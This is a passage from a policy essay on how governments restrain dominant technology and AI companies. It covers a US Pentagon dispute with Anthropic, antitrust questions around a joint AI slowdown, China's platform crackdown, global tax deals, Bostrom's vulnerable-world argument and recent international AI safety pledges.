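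The appeals court's reasoning could apply to far more companies than Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the hearing. But the government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models. If unpredictability and a lack of trust are enough to justify exclusion, officials could bar almost any AI supplier they fell out with. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in requesting a rehearing, said the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in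 mind.

Anthropic's case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The distinction between capacity and discretion helps identify what went wrong here, but did not prevent it. The government showed wide discretion and rather limited capacity. It could threaten a company with heavy losses within hours, yet needed up to six months to stop using that company's product. In April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its next model, Mythos.

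Competition among suppliers let the Pentagon walk away from a company whose terms it disliked, which a monopolist could have made very difficult. It also weakened Anthropic's attempt to limit what the government did, because other companies would accept the work. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Employees of OpenAI and Google nonetheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several trade associations. Weingast's model predicts roughly this mixture of responses when a government singles out one of several rivals.

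### When competitors want to slow down together

In the second case, the companies themselves wanted the government's help. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together to make it safer. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, publicly agreed that day. Within a week, four subscribers sued, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying users nationwide.

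Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or slow down. The table shows one developer's earnings in billions of dollars, minus the expected cost of accidents.

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 7 | −2 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 4, although both would get 7 by slowing down together. This is a problem for antitrust law because a price-fixing cartel has the same structure. Each member gains if all of them hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. A cartel's gains come from its customers, while a safety agreement's gains should come from avoiding accidents. To tell them apart, a court has to know how real the danger is, and the companies know more about that than anyone else.

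Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts have been skeptical of safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule against competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down alone and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. The subscribers may struggle to prove that a set of public statements amounted to an agreement.

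Antitrust law probably affects companies more by making them cautious than through court verdicts. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can deter useful cooperation. The forms of cooperation he lists carry very different risks. Testing each other's models or sharing accident reports need not reduce what customers can buy, but an agreement to pause development does so directly, even if it applies only after a model fails a safety test. In 2024 the American antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which left companies less certain about what the law allows.

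Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work did not need to wait for one. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history cooperate outside antitrust law.

Hawley's worry is essentially the same as Stigler's, since a waiver could help the leading companies agree on standards that newcomers cannot meet. If officials granted waivers company by company, they could also withhold them from critics, which is a realistic concern after the Pentagon dispute. A general rule would be safer on both counts. It could protect discussions of testing and accidents, exclude prices and release dates, require published records and expire after a few years. Pauses would need separate approval from a body with enough expertise to judge the danger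 for itself. The need for such a body is an argument for more state capacity, and the companies' own difficulty supports it.

### When state and company merge

The strong-state argument depends on the state and the largest firms being opponents. The political scientist Bremmer once expected either governments or technology companies to come out on top. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he now fears that they will merge into a "hybrid Leviathan", in which public institutions serve the goals of a small technology elite.

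Bremmer's main example is Musk, whose company SpaceX kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion and later refused to extend coverage for an attack near Crimea. Musk then spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to power and received broad authority over the federal government while still running his companies. But he left the administration in May 2025 and quarrelled publicly with Trump within days, so this kind of merger between private and state power may be less stable than Bremmer suggests.

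A merger between a company and the state differs from capture in that both sides gain power. The company gets contracts, data and protection from rivals, and the government gets tools it could not build itself. Either side can start a merger. Musk approached the state, whereas Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act would have drawn in an unwilling company. China's government has gone furthest in making technology firms serve its goals.

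Buterin's essay says people have reason to fear big business, big government and the mob, and it calls for many centres of power instead of one strong referee. A merger of government and business would especially undermine this plan, because its main remedy is for governments to make companies share their technology, and a government that benefits from a company's secrets has little reason to do so.

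## What happened when China's government disciplined its platforms?

Starting in late 2020, China's government halted a record share sale, fined several of the country's largest technology companies and made them change how they treated merchants. Because the government faced few legal limits, the campaign is the clearest recent test of whether a strong state can restrain its platforms and what happens to them when it does.

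The crackdown began with Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma had built out of the online retailer Alibaba. In October 2020 Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks they stopped Ant's $35 billion share sale, which would have been the largest in history. They also had a real concern, since Ant arranged huge numbers of loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books. A week later the government published draft antitrust rules for platforms, and Chinese technology shares lost more than $200 billion in two days, according to Fortune's *China’s clampdown on Internet industry has cost tech giants $200 billion* (2020).

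In December 2020 the Politburo, a small group of senior Communist Party leaders, called for an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital", according to *中国反垄断年度执法报告（2020）* (2021) by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's competition authority. The final rules for platforms took effect the day they were released in February 2021, less than three months after the draft, AVCJ reported.

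| Date | What the authorities did | Kind of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Halted Ant's $35 billion share sale | Financial |
| April 2021 | Fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) | Antitrust |
| July 2021 | Removed the ride-hailing company DiDi from app stores | Data security |
| July 2021 | Banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects | Education |
| October 2021 | Fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan ($0.5 billion) | Antitrust |
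| July 2022 | Fined DiDi 8.0 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) | Data security |
| July 2023 | Fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan ($1 billion) | Financial |

Only the fines on Alibaba and Meituan were antitrust penalties, although people often call the whole campaign an antitrust crackdown. Regulators fined DiDi for mishandling personal data, and their investigation began days after the company listed in New York.

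### Merchants and market shares

Alibaba had stopped merchants from multi-homing (selling on several platforms at once) by making them choose between its shopping sites and those of rivals such as JD.com and Pinduoduo, a practice known as "pick one from two". *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* (Khoo, Lai and Tian, 2025) describes how the company punished merchants who refused by keeping them out of promotions and burying their products in search results.

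SAMR's order to end the practice seems to have worked. Jiemian News' *E-commerce companies lure popular sellers after antitrust crackdown* reports that merchants could run promotions on several platforms during the next Singles Day, China's largest shopping event, and that once-surly account managers were no longer so. These reports are anecdotal, and most of the evidence of full compliance comes from the regulator itself, which announced in August 2024 that Alibaba had completely stopped the practice (Cheng, 2024, *Alibaba has stopped monopolistic practices, regulator says*).

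The order's effect on Alibaba's market share is less clear. By SAMR's count, Alibaba's share of Chinese online retail had already fallen from 76% in 2015 to 62% in 2019. It has fallen further since, largely because of Pinduoduo and the video app Douyin. The order made it easier for merchants to follow shoppers to these rivals, but both were growing quickly anyway.

Meituan still had 67% of Chinese food delivery in 2024, according to *Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization* (2026), about the same share as before its fine. Serious new competition came only in February 2025, when JD.com entered the market with money from its retail business. Within two months, JD.com complained that a competitor had revived "pick one from two", this time for delivery riders, as MLex's *JD.com criticizes resurgence of exclusive practices in food-delivery market* (2025) reports.

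The government had even less success getting platforms to open their services to each other. In September 2021 the industry ministry told platforms to stop blocking links to their rivals, but Alibaba's main shopping sites took about three years to fully accept WeChat Pay, owned by its rival Tencent. China Policy's *Alibaba completes three-year state rectification and integrates WeChat Pay* describes slow progress until late 2023, when a weak economy led the companies to cut side businesses. Commercial pressure may therefore have mattered as much as the ministry's orders. Checking that a contract no longer requires exclusivity is also much easier than making two companies' systems work well together.

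### Investment and new companies

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, is the best study of how China's February 2021 platform rules affected start-ups. It found that the rules discouraged new companies, the opposite of what we would expect if dominant platforms had been holding start-ups back. The study compared 41 industries where six large platforms had a strong presence with 127 where they did not. In the year after the rules, monthly venture investments in the first group fell by 22.7% relative to the second, and the number of new companies fell by 17.4%. Early-stage funding fell most.

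Investment in the exposed industries held roughly steady while it boomed elsewhere. According to an earlier version of the study, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023), the average exposed industry went from 3.4 investments a month to 3.1, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while the average unexposed industry went from 3.8 to 5.2. Chinese start-ups as a whole raised a record $131 billion in 2021, according to eMarketer's *Chinas tech startups generated a record 131B in 2021*.

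The earlier version also helps to separate the antitrust rules from the other measures.

| Comparison | Relative fall in investments | Relative fall in new companies |
|---|---|---|
| All industries in the main sample | 26.7% | 18.7% |
| Without six education-related industries | 25.3% | 14.5% |
| Only six months before and after the rules | 33.1% | 18.5% |

The tutoring ban therefore explains little of the fall in investment, but perhaps a fifth of the fall in new companies. The six-month comparison ends in July 2021, when the authorities acted against DiDi and the tutoring companies, so those measures cannot explain most of its result.

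Financial regulation is harder to rule out as a cause. Investment in the exposed industries did not fall behind in the three months after regulators halted Ant's share sale, which suggests that the halt alone was not the cause. But investors may have reacted late, and the exposed industries include payments and financial services.

Rong and colleagues left out investments by the six platforms, which also declined. ByteDance, for example, closed its strategic investment department in January 2022. Other investors may have become more cautious because a platform was now less likely to buy the start-ups they funded. They may also have feared that any start-up that grew large would become the government's next target. New companies in the exposed industries became less likely to resemble the big platforms. This fits the second explanation, and it meant that the platforms had fewer direct challengers.

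But the number of start-ups is an incomplete measure of competition. Alibaba lost customers mainly to companies that were already large by 2021, and the study would not count their growth as entry. The study also covers only the first year.

### What investors feared

Companies in Hong Kong's main technology index lost a combined $1.6 trillion in market value in the year after their February 2021 peak, according to Fortune (2022). This figure is a poor measure of antitrust's effect because it also reflects the data and tutoring rules, a slowing economy and fears that Chinese companies would have to leave American stock exchanges.

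Khoo and colleagues looked at Alibaba alone, measuring how far its shares moved beyond what the wider market's movements would explain. By that measure, the shares fell 8% to 18% when SAMR announced its investigation, but rose up to 9% when it imposed the largest antitrust fine in Chinese history.

The rise makes sense if investors had feared something worse. Suppose they thought there was an 80% chance that the investigation would cost a company $20 billion and a 20% chance that it would cost $200 billion, for an expected loss of $56 billion. If the penalty then cost $20 billion, the company would be worth $36 billion more than investors had thought the day before. Such fears were reasonable because Chinese law did not make clear which sales a fine should be based on or what would make it larger or smaller.

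The fine was only 4.2% of the value that Alibaba lost around the two announcements, which implies a loss of about $66 billion. Khoo and colleagues put the equivalent figure at 16% in the EU and 13% in the United States. They also combined data on similar companies to estimate how Alibaba would have done without the case, and found that the case had lowered its gross profit margin by 7% to 9%.

Fear of the government probably explains part of the fall in Alibaba's shares. They fell 17% to 25% relative to the market over the whole investigation, but JD.com's shares also fell 17% to 20%, even though JD.com stood to gain from the end of exclusivity. Investors apparently expected officials to go after other companies too.

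Investigations of American platforms in the United States and Europe had little effect on share prices when they began. Zhao's *Regulating big tech in China* attributes this to slower procedures and less certain outcomes. Chinese enforcement was also unpredictable, but in a different way. Investors in Google could doubt that a case would lead to any penalty for years, whereas investors in Alibaba could expect one soon but could not tell how severe it would be.

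### Speed and its price

SAMR decided the Alibaba case 107 days after announcing it, whereas the American case against Google's search business took more than five years. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* explains that the decision came only four days after the formal charges because Alibaba gave up its right to present a defence or request a hearing. A company might do this because it accepts the charges or because it fears what officials would do if it fought them, but either way, no one independent of the regulator tested its evidence.

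Chinese companies can challenge the regulator in court, but they rarely do. The antitrust law took effect in 2008, and the first lawsuit against a merger decision ended only in December 2024, when the drug company that brought it lost, according to the National Anti-Monopoly Bureau's *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2024)*. A 2022 amendment to the law explicitly placed antitrust work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

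The campaign made the companies less independent as well as less aggressive toward merchants. In 2021 Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion, for "common prosperity", President Xi Jinping's programme to reduce inequality. Each pledge was more than five times Alibaba's fine, and no court or published rule had required it. A state-backed investor took 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

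A government bound by courts could copy some of this. A court or the European Commission could order platforms to end "pick one from two," since ending it did not depend on the power to cancel a share sale. The speed would be harder to copy, because it came partly from the companies' reluctance to resist.

Other countries might see the same effect on start-ups, depending on its cause. If investors feared unpredictable officials, clear rules and a right of appeal should reduce the damage. If they stayed away because platforms could no longer buy start-ups, strict merger rules in Europe or America could have a similar effect. Rong and colleagues think the lesson applies beyond China and point to similar findings on privacy laws, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

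### The reversal and Trip.com

By 2023 the economy was weak and the government wanted private companies to invest again. It let DiDi return to app stores that January. A year later it raised the revenue thresholds above which companies must report mergers, and the number of reports fell by 15%. The National Anti-Monopoly Bureau lists only five abuse-of-dominance cases in 2024, four of them against water and gas suppliers and none against a large consumer platform. When SAMR declared Alibaba's three-year correction complete that August, it also promised to help the company become a "world-class enterprise".

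In 2025 the government began to worry that platforms were competing too hard. JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba were spending heavily on discounts to win food-delivery customers, and SAMR summoned them and told them to compete rationally. Some of these discounts were probably unsustainable, but companies find it hard to predict a regulator that discourages both exclusivity and price-cutting.

Large penalties returned in July 2026, when SAMR fined the travel company Trip.com 3.52 billion yuan and confiscated another 1.66 billion in illegal gains. According to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026), Trip.com had used its control over which hotels customers saw to make some hotels deal with it exclusively and offer it their lowest prices. The fine and confiscation together came to about 8% of the company's 2025 revenue, which Chen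 (2026) reports as 62.4 billion yuan in *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty*.

SAMR's investigation of Trip.com took only six months, but the company's exclusive deals had been running since 2020, according to Global Times' *China’s top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026). The deals continued throughout the earlier campaign, and the large fines Alibaba and Meituan paid for similar conduct did not deter Trip.com. SAMR did not act early despite its unusual power over companies.

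### AI companies

The government has treated its AI developers more as assets than as threats. In February 2025 Xi met a group of entrepreneurs that included Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The state had also taken a larger role in venture capital, as KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* describes. As a result, many young companies now depend on it for money as well as permission.

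This support comes with limits on who may buy a company. In 2026 Chinese regulators vetoed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore. They cited technology export controls, according to a news item published alongside Rong and colleagues' summary. The veto stopped Meta from buying a possible competitor, which an antitrust authority might also have wanted. But it also made it harder for founders and investors to profit by selling to a foreign company, after the earlier campaign had already made Chinese platforms less likely to buy.

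China has also used antitrust law against a foreign supplier. In December 2024 SAMR opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken the conditions China set in 2020 when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The investigation began a week after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China, and many observers saw it as retaliation, although Nvidia's power over the supply of AI chips is a reasonable concern for any competition authority.

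## Would it take global governance?

China's government could discipline Alibaba because the company's managers, merchants and customers were mostly in China. Most governments have to regulate platforms based abroad. Some therefore argue that only a worldwide authority can restrain the largest firms, because they operate everywhere and each government controls only its own territory. A platform's home state has the most control over it but also gains the most from its dominance. Any other state that acts alone risks retaliation or the loss of investment.

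Suppose a platform overcharges its customers by $100 billion a year. A quarter of the customers live in its home country, whose residents own 80% of the shares. The home country loses $25 billion as a customer and gains $80 billion as an owner, so it ends up $55 billion better off at the rest of the world's expense. This gives its regulators a reason to tolerate the overcharging. Regulators elsewhere have the opposite bias, since they have little reason to care if a rule costs foreign shareholders more than it saves local users.

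Ireland shows how far a state may go to keep investment. In 2016 the European Commission ordered it to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, which had its European headquarters there. Ireland fought the order in court for eight years and lost in 2024.

But a home state does not necessarily protect its platforms' profits as a single investor would. Shareholders are a minority of voters, and the US government has sued Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple even though Americans own much of their stock.

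### Trade pressure

The United States has repeatedly threatened countries that tax or regulate its technology companies. Its main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it judges unreasonable or discriminatory. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American lawmakers asked in July 2026 for a Section 301 investigation into the EU's Digital Markets Act and a related law on online content.

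The Commission fined Google €890 million two days later. The next day President Trump announced an investigation, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the EU's fines on Google exceeded 2% of the EU's budget, more than many member countries contribute. A trade specialist points out that such tariffs would mostly hit European exporters with no connection to technology (quoted in 冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). Those exporters then have a reason to lobby against the platform rules.

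Digital services taxes, which countries charge on the local revenue of large online companies, give a longer record of how governments respond.

| Country | Tax | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3% | Dropped in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks |
| India | 6% on online advertising | Abolished in April 2025, during trade talks |
| Britain | 2% | Kept in its May 2025 trade deal |
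| France | 3% | Kept, despite a June 2026 threat of 100% tariffs on French wine |

Trump has also threatened 100% tariffs on EU countries that plan new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

Canada sells about three quarters of its exports to the United States, and the EU about a fifth, which probably explains much of the difference between them. The EU has continued to enforce its platform rules and extended them to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. This suggests that a state needs a large domestic market more than it needs global agreement. The threats may still have kept the EU's fines low, but that is hard to tell from outside the Commission.

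Other tariff disputes make the pressure harder to measure. On the day of the Google fine, the White House announced tariffs on more than 60 countries, citing forced labour. In November 2026 the American trade office found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies justified action against them (USTR, 2026). A government facing several such disputes can't be sure that weaker platform rules would bring it lower tariffs.

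Rules made for one large market can sometimes change products elsewhere. When the EU required USB-C ports on phones, Apple put them on iPhones worldwide because a separate European model would have been expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The effect is weaker for software, since Apple could allow rival app stores in the EU and keep blocking them in most other countries.

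### The global minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that companies with yearly revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. Suppose a company earns $1 billion in a tax haven that charges 5%. Under the agreement, three kinds of government can collect the missing $100 million:

1. The haven itself can raise its tax on the company to 15%.
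2. If it does not, the company's home country can collect the difference.
3. If the home country does not either, other countries where the company operates can.

A haven therefore gains nothing by staying out, because the company pays the $100 million anyway. This is an answer to the argument from jurisdiction, since a group of willing countries can tax a company without the consent of the haven or the home country.

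The answer failed because the United States opposed it. Trump declared in January 2025 that the agreement had no force in the United States, and Congress considered an extra tax on investors from countries that used the third rule against American companies. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American companies from the second and third rules, and Congress dropped the proposed tax. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026, for financial years from 2026 onward.

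American companies still face the first rule and their own country's minimum tax. But the American tax is based on a company's average rate across foreign countries. If a company earns $1 billion in one country, taxed at 5%, and $1 billion in another, taxed at 25%, its average rate is 15% and it owes nothing more. Under the international rules, it would owe another $100 million for the first country.

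The minimum tax is the most ambitious limit on tax competition so far, and dozens of countries apply it. But the exemption shows that the home state of the largest companies could rewrite a worldwide agreement in their favour. The other half of the 2021 deal would have replaced digital services taxes by letting countries tax part of the largest companies' profits wherever their customers live, but it could not take effect without American ratification.

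### Taxing capital everywhere

A tax on profits does not apply to existing fortunes. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), the French economist Thomas Piketty proposed a global tax on wealth. One version would charge 1% a year on wealth between €1 million and €5 million, and 2% above that. He argued that inequality tends to grow when the return on capital exceeds the growth of the economy. If a fortune earns 5% a year, all of it reinvested, and the economy grows at 2%, after 50 years the fortune will be about 4.3 times as large relative to the economy. If a wealth tax cuts the return to 3%, it will be only about 1.6 times as large.

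Piketty wanted the tax to be global because owners can move their money or hide it abroad. He called the idea utopian, but thought Europe could start with a regional version. In 2024 the economist Gabriel Zucman proposed to the G20, a group of large economies, that billionaires pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. He estimated this would raise $200 billion to $250 billion from about 3,000 people. The G20 leaders agreed to cooperate on taxing the very rich, but did not set a rate.

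In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was probably wrong about the past but would be right about an economy where AI and robots can replace all human labour. Capital and labour have so far needed each other. In a standard model where output is proportional to

K^0.3 × L^0.7,

doubling the capital K while the number of workers L stays the same raises output by only 23%, so the return on each unit of capital falls by 38%. Extra machines are worth less without people to run them. If machines can do all the work, doubling the capital doubles output, and the return need not fall at all. Owners can then keep reinvesting at the same rate.

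If wages start at 70% of all income and stay flat while income from capital grows by 10% a year, workers' share falls to 12% after 30 years. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive tax on capital could then stop inequality from growing without limit. They think the tax would have to be global, because a factory that employs nobody can move to whichever country taxes it least.

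The conclusion is sound if AI replaces labour completely, but much weaker if people keep doing even a modest share of valuable work that machines cannot. The need for a worldwide tax is also less certain, because capital may be less mobile than Trammell and Patel expect. Data centres require land, electricity and a government that will protect them. The United States already taxes its citizens wherever they live. If it and a few other countries taxed their richest residents' worldwide wealth, and charged those who gave up citizenship, they could reach most large fortunes without every country's agreement, though they might choose not to.

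Buterin objects that a global wealth tax does nothing to limit powerful governments and might well strengthen them by giving them the money. China's government influences many companies in which it owns little or nothing, and a wealth tax would not reduce that influence. The tax could reduce the influence of billionaires, but someone else would have to restrain the governments that collect it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

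The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a different case for global governance, based on security. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, the balls have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one with sand and a microwave oven.

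He hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually produce such a ball, making devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even if it greatly harmed them.

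Suppose a technology lets any of a million people cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries that year is 63%. If police everywhere stop 99% of attempts, the risk of catastrophe falls to about 1% a year, which still adds up to 39% over 50 years. If a country with a tenth of these people does no policing, the risk rises to about 10% a year. Keeping the risk low would require almost every state to take part and the police to stop almost every attempt.

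Bostrom describes one extreme response, in which everybody wears a device that constantly records them and alerts the authorities to suspicious behaviour. He does not recommend building such a system now or claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks most people underestimate how much surveillance and global governance a black ball might require. Policing individuals would not help with black balls that tempt governments themselves, for example by giving an advantage to whichever country attacks first.

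Bostrom had earlier introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI system or even a set of global norms with effective enforcement. A singleton could solve any coordination problem, including a race to develop dangerous technology, but it would not necessarily use that power well.

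This argument matters more for AI than for search, where Google's dominance would not endanger civilisation even if it lasted forever. For AI, the argument conflicts with the case for spreading technology widely. If a model could help people make weapons capable of killing millions, keeping it with a few closely watched developers would be safer than releasing thousands of copies that nobody can recall. The same policy therefore cannot guard against both monopolies and black balls. People disagree about whether AI will be a black ball, and defensive technology, such as better screening for new diseases, could make spreading AI much safer.

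### The case against a world state

Immanuel Kant wanted to end war but opposed one state absorbing the rest. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He accepted a world republic as right in theory, but since states would not agree to one, he proposed a voluntary federation of free republics. Modern communications have weakened his point about distance, but they have also made it easier for a distant government to watch people.

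The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), argues that totalitarian governments have ended partly because other countries were not totalitarian. Citizens of the Soviet bloc could compare their lives with those of people in the West, and Soviet leaders had to reform or fall behind militarily. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind. Caplan put the chance of one arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand at 5%, which he acknowledged was a guess. The mechanism is plausible, though, and applies even to a world government that starts out well.

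A world state would also make it impossible to leave. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because around three million people had already left. Even people who stay benefit from being able to go, because a government that might lose its doctors and engineers has a reason to treat them better. But companies and fortunes can leave too, which is the problem a global tax is meant to solve. A partial solution is to keep borders open to people while making it harder for their wealth to escape tax when they move. A worldwide tax treaty could do that without a world police force.

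Suppose a world government would lower the chance of a global catastrophe from 10% to 2%, but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 10%. Such a government would be worth having only if the catastrophe were more than about 1.1 times as bad as the tyranny. Nobody knows these probabilities, and the tyranny would be unusually hard to reverse, which is a strong reason to try weaker arrangements before creating a body that no one could remove from power.

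### Restraint without a world government

The first plan to control nuclear weapons would have created something close to a world authority. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international agency own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, and that no country be able to veto punishments for violations. The Soviet Union wanted America to give up its bombs first, and the plan failed. Narrower agreements followed, including the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, though alliances and cost also held the number down.

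The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is more encouraging. Every country eventually joined this treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they have eliminated about 99% of those chemicals. The treaty restricted trade in them with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out unattractive. The industry also had substitutes ready, but no substitute would let a platform give up its dominance painlessly.

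Competition authorities cooperate more loosely. More than 130 belong to the International Competition Network, which recommends good practice but cannot order anyone to follow it. Authorities can share theories and coordinate timetables, but they usually need a company's consent to exchange its confidential documents. They also disagree, as when the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001 after American officials had cleared it. Constantin describes a similar split over whether Google should sell its ad exchange. Countries tried to negotiate common competition rules at the World Trade Organization but gave up in 2004. Some disagreement is useful, because if a single worldwide authority wrongly excused a monopoly, nobody else could act.

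In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney offers a theory of how states could restrain each other without a ruler. He argues that people are in danger both under anarchy, where nobody restrains violence, and under hierarchy, where one power can do as it likes. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which each member accepts limits and helps enforce them on the others. His main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war on each other but kept their own militias, and the federal government had only a small army.

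Mutual restraint can fail badly. Deudney's example ended in civil war over slavery, which the union had been unable to settle. But mutual restraint is better suited than a singleton to the problem of a power that itself needs restraining. With AI, states might inspect one another's largest data centres and agree on which tests a model must pass, while each keeps its own regulator and courts. Concentration in the chip industry would make inspection easier, because inspectors could count advanced chips at the few companies that make them. More competition among chipmakers would lower prices for customers but make inspection harder.

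### What exists for AI

International AI agreements so far consist almost entirely of talks and promises. The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 (杨, 2026, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*). The UN also has a scientific panel meant to give all countries the same evidence. In September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). Smaller groups have agreed on specifics more easily. In October, for example, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information on AI risks and explore joint testing (Cabinet Office, 2026, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*).

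The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting President Macron hosted on November 9. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI.

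| | On the November 10 list | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | United States, China |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Google, Meta |

The signatories promised to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also agreed to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that a company could easily use to refuse.

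The Paris Call sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting, but the US did not sign. In September, Trump had gathered technology executives to sign a separate agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made promises in Paris that their own government has not endorsed and no foreign government can easily enforce.

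At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and urged countries to create a framework for managing its risks within a year, with independent oversight (allAfrica, 2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable like the makers of aircraft and medicines (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

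Neither the Paris Call nor Guterres's proposal would limit any company's market power. The Barbados summit came closer to addressing concentration. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Those countries would still have to buy the chips, most likely from Nvidia. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing to accept outside oversight of their companies.
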